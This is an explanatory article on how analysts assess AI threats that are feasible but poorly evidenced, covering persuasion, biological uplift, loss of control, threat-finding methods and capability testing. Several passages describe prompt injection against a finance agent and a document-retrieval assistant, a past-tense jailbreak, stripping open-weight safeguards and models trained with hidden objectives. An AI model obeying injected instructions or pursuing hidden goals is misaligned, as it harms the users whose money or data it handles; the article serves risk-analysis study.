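# Assessing AI threats that are technically feasible but poorly evidenced

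## What a feasible but poorly evidenced threat is

A *feasible threat* is a harmful act or event that existing or near-term technology has proved able to produce, at least under test conditions. A threat is *poorly evidenced* when there are too few recorded real-world cases to calculate how often it occurs. Much of the study of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns threats that are both feasible and poorly evidenced, because AI systems change within months while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect. Analysts cannot dismiss these threats as fantasy, even though they have no recorded rate to work from.

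Persuasion by AI is one example of a threat that is feasible but poorly evidenced. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment developed with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews experiments on it. In one of the larger experiments, with 76,977 participants, a conversation of two or more turns with an AI system about policy issues shifted people's views by about 12 percentage points (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). In another, with 25,982 participants, short texts on policy shifted readers' views by 9 points when written by an AI system and by 8 when written by a human. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations run with their own models found little sign that people had widely shared the output, and only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social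 media is classed as AI-generated. These findings predate December 2025, the report's cutoff for evidence, and document attempts at influence but not how often they succeed.

### Risk and its missing term

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Security analysts have long worked with much the same definition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, applies it to the misuse of such models: identify the threats and their potential impacts, assess how likely they are, and treat risk as likelihood and impact combined. The simplest way of combining them is to multiply:

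risk = likelihood × severity

A feasible but poorly evidenced threat lacks an estimate of how likely it is. Analysts usually estimate likelihood by counting. A road-safety office, for example, divides recorded crashes by miles driven, and the resulting rate is good enough to plan with. For AI persuasion, there is no comparable count of campaigns that changed an outcome, or of occasions when a campaign could have changed one.

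The gap matters more than it may seem to, because the missing number can vary over such a wide range. Take an invented case: a manipulation campaign that would do 100 million dollars of damage if it succeeded. At a likelihood of one in ten per year, the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. At one in ten thousand it is 10,000 dollars. A safeguard that costs a million a year and prevented the harm entirely would be a bargain on the first assumption and a waste on the second, and nothing in a laboratory result about persuasiveness tells the buyer which assumption to make. (Severity is often uncertain as well, but analysts can usually say something about it by working through who would be hurt and how.)

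### Can it be done, will it happen, how bad would it be

Much of the confusion in arguments about AI threats comes from mixing up three questions that each need their own evidence: whether the harm is possible, whether a person or AI system will cause it, and how bad it would be.

For biological weapons, the evidence of AI capability is much stronger than the evidence about attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This is strong evidence of one capability but weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker would also need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Some experts hold that these requirements still stop most novices. Other studies have measured *uplift*, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do with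 other available means. Earlier ones found little or no effect, while a more recent one found substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon. None of them measured whether anyone wants to attempt an attack. Bengio and colleagues say the main evidence gap in this field is in turning demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk.

A little arithmetic makes the point more general. Write the likelihood of a harm as a product of two factors:

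P(harm) = P(feasible) × P(someone attempts it and succeeds, given that it is feasible)

Suppose that before a demonstration an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that the harm was feasible. A successful test raises the first factor from one half to one, which doubles the estimate. The second factor might still be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the test provides little evidence about which. A public demonstration can also raise the second factor by teaching or encouraging an attacker, but claiming that it has done so requires evidence about attackers.

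Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for *loss of control*, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The system must be capable enough, it must have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to cause harm. With human misuse, the corresponding factors are the attackers and their incentives, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also treats separately from harmful applications. In both cases capability is only one of several conditions, but it is the one laboratories are best equipped to test.

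Feasibility comes in degrees. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, which is a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that something can be done at least once, usually under favourable conditions. It does not show that a saboteur inside a company could plant such an objective in a leading model and get it past the security staff. Bengio and colleagues think the practical feasibility of such tampering has not been established, and they report that researchers disagree about whether security measures will be enough to prevent it.

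People easily treat a threat's severity as a sign of its likelihood. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, others find such outcomes implausible, and Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. That severity is a reason to examine the threat closely, but it isn't evidence that the threat will materialise.

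### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between *risk*, which can be measured, and *uncertainty*, which can't. Daniel Ellsberg later illustrated the difference with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one in three, which is a risk in Knight's sense. The chance of drawing yellow is uncertain because it could be anything from zero to two in three. People treat the two situations differently when offered bets on the urn. The player does know that the chance of yellow is at most two in three. Uncertain probabilities often have limits like this, and analysts of rare threats depend on them a good deal.

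Ellsberg's player at least knows which colours may be drawn, but in practice people often don't know the possible outcomes either. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), a philosopher's paper on the nanotechnology debate, uses *great uncertainty* for situations in which more than the probabilities is unknown. Decision-makers may not know what options they have, what consequences could follow, whether they can rely on experts, or how to value the outcomes. *Deep uncertainty* is another name for this condition, and it also covers cases where the probabilities or outcomes are disputed rather than unknown.

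The persuasion case shows all four to some degree. On options, studies have not found that labelling content as AI-generated reduces manipulation, and a developer who wants to train a model to be truthful must first decide what counts as true. The consequences might be limited to a few changed opinions or extend to a general loss of trust in public information. Expert knowledge is patchy. Some studies find that tailoring a message to its reader adds about 3 percentage points of persuasion, while others find a small effect or none. Valuing the outcome may be the hardest part, because researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and harmful manipulation begins, so two analysts could agree on the facts of a campaign and still disagree about whether it did any harm.

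Hansson complained that people had turned to risk analysis for help it could not give. The discipline developed around well-defined dangers from well-known technologies, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb or the chance that a particular chemical causes cancer, and its tools fail where no meaningful probability is available. Debate then tends to fall back on what he calls *mere possibility arguments*, which draw a conclusion about what to do from the mere fact that something could happen. He was writing about devices that nobody knew how to build, such as the implants for controlling behaviour that worried critics of nanotechnology. An AI threat that has passed a test differs from these because its feasibility is at least partly established, although its likelihood, and often its consequences, remain uncertain.

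### Observed, imagined and unimagined threats

Threats also differ in whether anyone has encountered or thought of them. *Observed* threats have already produced victims. Criminals have used cloned voices and faked video to trick company executives into authorising transfers of millions. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. An observed threat can still be poorly evidenced. Bengio and colleagues note that the monthly number of reported incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021, but totals from a database of reported incidents are not rates, and they mostly reflect what people notice and choose to report.

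*Imagined but unobserved* threats are those that somebody has described but nobody has recorded. One example is loss of control in the severe form that Bengio and colleagues discuss. They call the scenarios hypothesised and judged, on the evidence they reviewed, that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring them about. Some threats in this class have passed a laboratory test and lack only a real-world case, while others still lack the test. An analyst who labels them all "speculative" loses this useful information.

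The remaining threats are those nobody has yet imagined. Bengio and colleagues call them "unknown unknowns" and doubt that anyone can predict whether present safeguards will hold against them. Examples can be identified only in retrospect. A modest example is the discovery that users could get past a model's safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense, which Bengio and colleagues cite to show that testing before release fails to anticipate every weakness. An analyst cannot assign a probability to an event that is not on the list, so the most an analyst can do is lengthen the list and keep some general capacity to cope with surprises.

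A threat can change class, sometimes quickly. An imagined threat becomes an observed one when its first case is documented, so the assessment has to include a date.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues conclude that for most AI risks, there is still little systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are. The reasons vary with the threat. Victims of AI-enabled fraud keep quiet out of embarrassment, and so do institutions. Cyberattacks leave plenty of traces, but investigators can seldom tell whether AI made the difference, since a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. In biology, researchers who tested AI assistance with real weapons work might break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so they use harmless substitutes such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Much of the other relevant data is classified. Developers also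 hold unpublished information about their own systems.

Evidence is also lacking on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timeframe of emerging risks, according to the 2026 edition of the international AI safety report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Better reporting would fill in some of the missing counts, but it would not settle what to count when the harm is, for example, a slow loss of public trust.

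This shortage of evidence creates what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be needless, ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared. The choice is harder because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Waiting has another drawback for the gravest threats, because conclusive evidence of how often they occur could only come from a series of actual attacks.

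Companies have already had to decide under these conditions. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with added safeguards against weapons-related requests. OpenAI described its step as precautionary, given a lack of definitive evidence, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that further testing would show its model had reached the relevant threshold. Neither company had an estimate of the probability of an attack. It is difficult to block dangerous uses of biological knowledge without hampering medical research that draws on the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and people disagree about how much evidence policymakers should demand before they act.

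There is no standard procedure for assessing these threats. Bengio and colleagues find only limited standardisation in AI risk management, so an analyst has to assemble the steps from several fields, including AI risk research, the philosophy of uncertainty, and the analysis of terrorism, biosecurity and software security. The analyst first looks for threats before they have happened, tests whether they are feasible, and sets aside bare possibilities that deserve no attention. For the remaining threats, the analyst then judges who could act on them and what obstacles they would face, works out what can be inferred from the lack of recorded cases, and estimates ranges for likelihood and harm. Finally, the analyst chooses a response that does not depend on a reliable probability.

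## Finding threats before they have happened

The easiest threats to list are the ones that have already hurt somebody. An analyst who lists only those will miss new ones, and AI changes a good deal every few months. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think it adds to the difficulty of listing possible catastrophes before estimating the probability of each.

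The standard example, which comes from outside AI, is American policymakers' failure to foresee that hijackers would use airliners as weapons on September 11, 2001. The official inquiry blamed a "failure of imagination". Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how that failure has troubled policymakers since, and why simulations, war games, worst-case planning and even science fiction came to seem sensible preparation.

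More disciplined methods start from something definite, such as a capability, a harm or an existing list. An invented example shows how they differ. A town's finance office gives an AI agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) access to its email and supplier records. The agent may pay any invoice under $1,000 without approval.

### Working forward from a capability

In a forward search, analysts start with something the system can do, then work out what somebody could use it for and what would happen next. Engineers draw the result as an *event tree*, which branches wherever events could go more than one way.

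The town's agent reads email from strangers, so a stranger can send it text that it might take for an instruction. If the agent obeys, it pays a false invoice. If the invoice is for 990 dollars, no human reviews it. If the office reconciles its accounts only once a year, the stranger can send fifty more. Some branches of this scenario end harmlessly, and the analyst should record those too, because they show which safeguard the town relies on.

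Forward searches are good at finding uses that nobody intended, but they have no clear stopping point. Starting from "reads email", a search also leads to leaked medical details and to insults sent in the town's name, and the method provides no way to decide which branch is worth the time to investigate.

### Working backward from a harm

In a backward search, analysts start with the harm and work out what could have caused it. They can use a *fishbone diagram*, in which the head of the fish is the harm, the ribs are broad kinds of cause, and the smaller bones are particular causes. For the town, the head might be "our money is in a stranger's account" and the ribs might be people, procedures, software and suppliers. One cause under suppliers might be that a thief takes over a real supplier's email account and sends new bank details from the correct address. The forward search missed this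 case because it began with email from strangers.

A *fault tree* is stricter, because it joins the causes with "and" and "or":

loss = (false invoice AND agent accepts it AND amount under limit) OR (false invoice AND clerk approves it)

Preventing any one of the conditions joined by "and" blocks that route. Both routes need a false invoice, so keeping false invoices out would block both, whereas lowering the agent's limit would leave open the route that relies on a careless clerk.

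In a *pre-mortem*, a group assumes that a project has already failed, and each person writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method as a way of checking plans. It helps because explaining a failure is easier than predicting one, and because it gives colleagues with doubts permission to voice them. For example, finance staff might imagine that it is next December and 60,000 dollars are missing. One person writes that a fraudster split a large bill into pieces that each fell under the limit. Another writes that the agent treated every payment reminder as a new bill, which would mean there was no fraudster.

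### Borrowing other people's lists and knowledge

The results of both kinds of search depend on who does the thinking, so analysts also borrow taxonomies, which sort threats by type and prompt them to consider types that nobody has mentioned. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) builds its scenarios from six two-sided axes, including whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the person using the capability has authority to do so, and whether the system acts alone or waits for a human. It selects three axes for each class of crisis. A biological scenario, for instance, varies by intent, authority and how widely people have access to the capability. Three axes with two sides each give eight combinations, some of which nobody would have thought of unprompted. In the finance office, "intended" and "authorised" together describe an official who is entitled to use the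 agent and uses it to pay his brother's firm.

Past incidents help when the analyst adapts them to the case at hand. For example, criminals have already used cloned voices to get money from companies, so the town can ask what a caller with a clone of the treasurer's voice might achieve. The caller might persuade a clerk to raise the agent's limit.

People who did the work before an AI agent took it over can also help identify threats. A clerk who used to pay invoices may mention that suppliers change their bank details several times a year, and that she always called them on the old number to confirm the change. She never wrote this down, so nobody built the check into the agent, and a fraudster posing as a supplier could redirect a payment. A general taxonomy of AI hazards is unlikely to include this threat, but a five-minute conversation with the clerk would reveal it.

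### Mapping a system aspect by aspect

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these techniques in one procedure. *Probabilistic risk assessment* came to prominence in the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to find sequences of events that could damage a reactor core. Engineers break the plant into components, trace how failures combine, and calculate the overall risk from each component's failure rate. A modern AI model does not divide into components with known failure rates, and it may also fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

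Wisakanto and colleagues therefore divide the system by its *aspects*, which fall into four categories:

- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning or recognising patterns.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about, such as biochemistry or computer security.
- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are the parts of human life and the natural world where harm could land.

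The taxonomy has five levels: these categories, groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The top three levels are meant to be comprehensive. The lowest two only give examples, so assessors have to add hazards that fit the system they are assessing. To find these, they can adapt catalogues from older fields. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques used by computer attackers, has an entry on phishing, which an assessor might adapt to cover AI-written messages tailored to each victim. Assessors can also consult incident collections and experts, or have a language model suggest ideas for a person to review.

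The assessor then uses three exercises to identify hazards from the aspects. In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor raises one aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. For the town's agent, this might mean removing a payment limit of 1,000 dollars, so that a thief who would have needed repeated payments to empty the account could do it with a single email.

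*Competence-incompetence analysis* distinguishes harm caused when a system succeeds at something unwanted from harm caused when it fails at something wanted. Standard tests catch many such failures. Wisakanto and colleagues think that harmful success is harder to test for and likely to do more damage, and they pay particular attention to cases that combine success and failure, such as an agent that is very good at clearing a town's backlog of bills but very bad at noticing that the town disputes one of them.

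*Aspect interaction analysis* examines pairs of aspects to see whether together they open or widen a route to harm in a way that neither would alone. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A taxonomy with 50 aspects would have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Yet some dangers require three aspects at once, such as strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system. For these larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues advise cataloguing threats that people have recorded or thought up, rather than working through every combination.

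The assessor next traces how each hazard could lead to harm. This pathway has six elements, which the framework illustrates with an assistant that answers questions from a store of documents.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The feature of the system where the path begins | The assistant takes outside documents into its store |
| Source hazard | The first danger the feature creates | An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions |
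| Intermediate step | A state the risk passes through | The assistant processes the document and stores it |
| Propagation operator | The way the risk spreads or changes between steps | A routine question retrieves the document, and the assistant follows the instructions |
| Terminal hazard | The last stage before harm | The assistant forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | The area where the harm lands | Individuals' privacy and security |

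The propagation operators are the most useful addition, because they let an assessor see how a small hazard grows. One is *accrual*, in which small harms add up. Another is *correlation*, as when many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models and the same bias turns up in all of them. Correlation makes the finance office case much more serious. One town losing 990 dollars is a nuisance, but if a thousand towns buy the same agent, an email that fools one town's agent will probably fool the rest.

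Assessors trace pathways in both directions. They work forward from the aspects, then backward from harms, including harms that have really occurred, and use the backward pass to check what the forward pass left out. (Wisakanto and colleagues list fishbone diagrams as an aid to forward tracing, though a fishbone usually starts from the effect.)

None of this lists every threat, which Wisakanto and colleagues regard as impossible. They describe their procedure as sampling, in which the assessor uses the taxonomy to spread attention over the whole space of threats and examines a selection of points within it. They accept less depth on each threat in exchange for this breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible at this stage, when the aim is to avoid missing something large. But two teams using the same taxonomy could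 still identify different threats, since each fills in the lowest levels itself.

### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

In October 2026, the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School used backward reasoning to examine how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about and which decisions would have made it possible. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and colleagues, counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that they chose these thresholds because some laws on advanced AI use them to define a critical incident or risk.

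The paper reviews current evidence on how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, throughout a model's life, could contribute to the first major attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may happen. The focus on mistakes makes the paper more practical than a list of weapons, because developers and governments can correct their own mistakes.

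Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, and to involve one of two kinds of model. The first is a poorly protected *closed-weight* model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a developer who keeps them private controls all access to the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. Casper thinks that these measures together work very well against consistent misuse, but that some companies don't apply them fully.

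The other kind is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and alter. Removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and often somebody has already done it. Casper says a search of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, returns about 15,000 "uncensored" versions.

He is less definite about timing. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks, where there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far. Open models run about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks an open model could match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

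Others can check the six-month lag, and it supports the claim that dangerous capabilities will spread, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anybody will use them for terrorism. Casper's view that something will eventually happen is based on the tendency of harmful AI capabilities to proliferate, which also bears on feasibility more than on intent. The nine predictions should eventually help readers judge the analysis, although a prediction about how the first attack will happen can't be fully checked until there has been one.

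The pre-mortem looks for a narrower range of threats than its title suggests. Casper says that its three kinds of attack are the ones that AI companies and government institutes already worry about. Starting with these lets the paper discuss causes in detail, but made it unlikely to include any other kind of attack.

### What AI companies commit to looking for

AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk have scored poorly on identifying risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On identifying risks, the median was 16%, and a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored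 47%.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their policies focused on categories fixed in advance, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and included no process for detecting threats outside them. Stelling and colleagues consider this gap more serious for AI than for older industries. Aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but some AI harms might be irreversible or worldwide and would leave no chance to learn.

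The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company that scores zero may still run open-ended searches for new threats. Written promises still matter because laws have begun to refer to these documents. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to a million dollars when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that never committed to looking for new threats would probably not violate its framework by failing to look. The scores apply only to the 2025 versions of the documents, which companies revise. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification.

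### Why no list is complete

Some taxonomies claim to be exhaustive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every event in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories. Four cover killings intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system, and the fifth covers unintended events. The claim is reasonable, since every such event is either intended or not. But the "unintended" category includes every accident that nobody has thought of yet, and knowing that the category exists does not help anyone prepare for those accidents.

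An analyst might hope to estimate what is missing. Ecologists do this with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two teams list threats to the town's finance office. One lists 20 and the other 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The teams have found 23 different threats between them, so about two would be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find, both of which are unlikely. Analysts read the same papers and remember the same news, so their lists can overlap even when both are incomplete. If two teams had the same blind spots and produced identical lists, the formula would give an estimate of zero missing threats. Heavy overlap is therefore almost no evidence that a list is complete, although little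 overlap is good evidence that it is incomplete. Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps. A language model is a doubtful substitute for an outsider, because it learned from much the same writing as the experts did.

Attention is also limited, so a vivid threat can crowd out a duller one that is already on the list. American counterterrorism officials made this mistake twice within a few years. Before September 11, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, key officials were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Afterwards, and especially after someone mailed letters containing anthrax that autumn, officials feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts how the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false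 belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might pass them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Over the next two decades, terrorists who experimented with such weapons produced only fairly crude ones. After 2001, officials could imagine new threats, but they lacked a way to check one against the evidence before it displaced everything else.

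### Novel threats and incremental ones

Some critics think AI risk analysis is repeating the mistake by looking for new catastrophes while AI makes ordinary violence a little more effective each year. The best evidence for this comes from interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, reported by their interviewer in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. Few lists of AI hazards would include the last of these. The interviews are former fighters' recollections and do not show how many deaths AI added, but they describe a range of uses that a search confined to biological, chemical and cyber attacks would miss.

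Small gains can also build on one another. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) describes a hypothetical in which militants use AI translation into Bambara, a West African language, to learn how to operate and maintain a captured machine gun. The gun makes their next raid more likely to succeed, and AI then helps them use the weapons they capture in it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". History offers some support. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* traces the origins of modern terrorism partly to dynamite, but also to the telegraph and the steam-powered printing press, which an analyst in the 1860s who looked only at weapons would have missed.

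Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers disclaim any special knowledge of AI, argues more broadly that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that analysts should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. This is sound advice about method, and close to what Wisakanto and colleagues do. But when used as a forecast, it relies on the past to show what can happen, a weakness Carpenter and colleagues warned of.

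Defenders of the focus on catastrophe reply that AI changes the worst cases most. In a study of the Islamic State's use of AI, Broekaret and Clarke find that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda, though they add that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. *History of Hype* similarly argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. There is also a practical reason to spend scarce analytical effort on rare catastrophes. Incremental harms leave traces as they occur, so police and journalists will find many of them unprompted, but an engineered epidemic might not be detected until it had already begun.

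That last argument is weaker than it looks. If the former members are right, Boko Haram had been using AI for about two years before the interviewer first spoke to them in 2025, and some of that use helped the group learn to arm drones, which is a new capability rather than a small gain in efficiency.

The bias comes from the choice of starting points and the cut-off, not from the search methods. An analyst who starts from "translates and explains technical manuals" can reach the machine gun as easily as the pathogen. Twenty attacks that each kill ten people cause 200 deaths, but none counts as a major event under the Belfer threshold. To include incremental threats, an analyst can set a second threshold for the total harm from many small attacks in a year.

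## Testing whether a threat is feasible

A list of possible threats usually mixes things an AI system can already do with things nobody has got one to do. Testing separates the two, though imperfectly. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the testing into three stages: *plausibility* (can the AI system be put to a particular harmful use at all?), *performance* (how well does it do it?) and *observed use* (does anybody use it that way?).

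### Plausibility, performance and observed use

To test whether a threat is feasible, researchers work out which skills it requires, decide what would count as success, and then try to produce that result once. If one team accepts a correct outline as success and another requires a finished product, they will draw opposite conclusions from the same outline.

The usual method is *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm or help someone cause it. They reword requests, work around refusals and connect the model to other software. They may also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further on examples of the task. A model that still cannot do the task after this training is unlikely to do it by default, so fine-tuning is one of the more convincing ways to show that a model lacks an ability. However, fine-tuning can also produce a more dangerous model, which someone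 must then keep secure.

A company's own staff know its model best, but they may know little about virology and may feel pressure to release it. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but they often sign non-disclosure agreements that could stop them from objecting if the company misdescribes their findings. Goldstein and Sastry also consider having an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, run the process. Other AI models can do part of the work, because it is often easier to judge an output than to produce one.

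Plausibility tests are fairly quick, and developers can run them before release. But a system that can do a task once is not necessarily useful for it, so the performance stage measures quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. *Benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are cheap and easy to repeat, but they can mislead. A model may have been trained on the answers, or it may score well by exploiting a quirk, such as the correct option usually being the longest.

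Experiments come closer to real use. In one that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. Researchers cannot run similar experiments for most serious harms. For example, they would have to give a propaganda agency a new model to learn exactly how the agency would use it.

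Performance tests also need to compare the model with whatever people would use instead. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that the chatbots helped more than search would. Later studies that included a comparison had less alarming and more mixed results. The comparison should also cover cost, because a model that writes malware no better than existing tools, and at greater expense, adds little to the threat even though it can do the job.

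At the observed-use stage, investigators look at who uses the system, what they do with it and how often. Companies can monitor their own users, while journalists and open-source investigators can look for misuse of models that anyone can download. Investigators can use incident databases to compare cases. Real use often differs from what analysts expected. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

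Monitoring has produced some evidence about biological threats. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic stopped several scientists this year from using its models in research that could contribute to biological weapons. This is direct evidence of how people use the models, but such research is not necessarily an attempt to build a weapon. Evidence from observed use is also limited because people hide misuse, the cases investigators catch may differ from those they miss, and what people did with last year's model may be a poor guide to what they will do with the next. It is even harder to interpret a lack of observed misuse.

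In practice the stages overlap, since a newly discovered misuse can lead researchers to red-team again. The framework also mainly covers people misusing systems, so it needs some adjustment for AI agents that cause harm without anyone asking them to.

### When a threat is plausible enough

Testers often cannot try the harmful task itself, for legal or ethical reasons, so they try a similar one. For example, if a system can design new harmless chemicals, Goldstein and Sastry think it may be plausible that it could also design harmful ones. There is no standard measure of how similar the substitute task must be. Testers have to weigh the risk of wasting some money on further tests of an implausible threat against the risk of dismissing a plausible one, which may then get no further attention.

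Because the second mistake is usually worse, Goldstein and Sastry suggest borrowing the *safety margin* from engineering, where a designer makes a bridge strong enough for more than the heaviest load anyone expects. For AI, the margin reflects how much people might improve a model after its original training, through fine-tuning, better prompts or extra tools. The tester then treats Y as plausible if

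measured score + margin ≥ score needed for Y

Suppose experts think a model would need to score 70% on a set of planning tasks to be of real help to an attacker, and the model scores 61%. If later improvements added between 5 and 12 points to earlier models' scores, a cautious tester would add 12, get 73% and treat the threat as plausible, while a less cautious tester would add 5, get 66% and drop it. The conclusion therefore depends on the measured score and on two judgements, the 70% threshold and the margin added for later improvements.

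A tester can at least make those judgements before seeing the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, argues for this approach in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It specifies who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the test must cover and what participants without the model may use. It considers only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. It calls uplift "material" when it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Someone still has to decide how large that is, but a company that writes the number down beforehand will find it harder to change after seeing the results.

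### Why a failed test proves little

When red-teamers fail to make a model do something, either the model cannot do it or they have not found the right way to ask. Goldstein and Sastry call this the *capability elicitation problem*. AI models often have abilities that their developers did not predict, and people discover them largely by trial and error. One team improved a model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" before the task. It is hard to be confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability when a similarly odd prompt might reveal it.

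A rough calculation shows how easily testers can miss something. Suppose one attempt in a thousand would bring out a certain capability, and a red team makes 500 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the team will probably report that the model cannot do it. If 100,000 people each try once after the release, about 100 of them will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because testers learn as they go, but members of the public learn too and pass on whatever works.

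Participants in an experiment can also fail to bring out a model's full capability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult questions to answer on a computer, some of them with help from large language models (LLMs). The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Scoring rules can also hide a capability. On one task, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero when it refused to answer. That is a sensible way to measure what the released product does, but it doesn't measure what the model could do with its refusals removed.

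Companies often have the best elicitation techniques, but wanting to release the model gives them another reason to stop testing early. Careful evaluators therefore report a negative result with details of how many people tried, for how long, and with what tools and access. For example, they might write that six testers could not get the model to do a task in two weeks, which is a weaker claim than that the model cannot do it.

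### A ladder of evidence

Evidence of feasibility can be ranked by how much of the real threat it reproduces.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | There is a route worth testing | Whether any system can follow it |
| Success on separate components | Each step tested is achievable | Whether the steps work together, and whether an untested step blocks the route |
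| Proof of concept | The harm is possible at least once, in the conditions of the test | How often it would work, and for whom |
| Complete run in a realistic setting | The whole route works against ordinary obstacles | Whether people less skilled than the testers could manage it |
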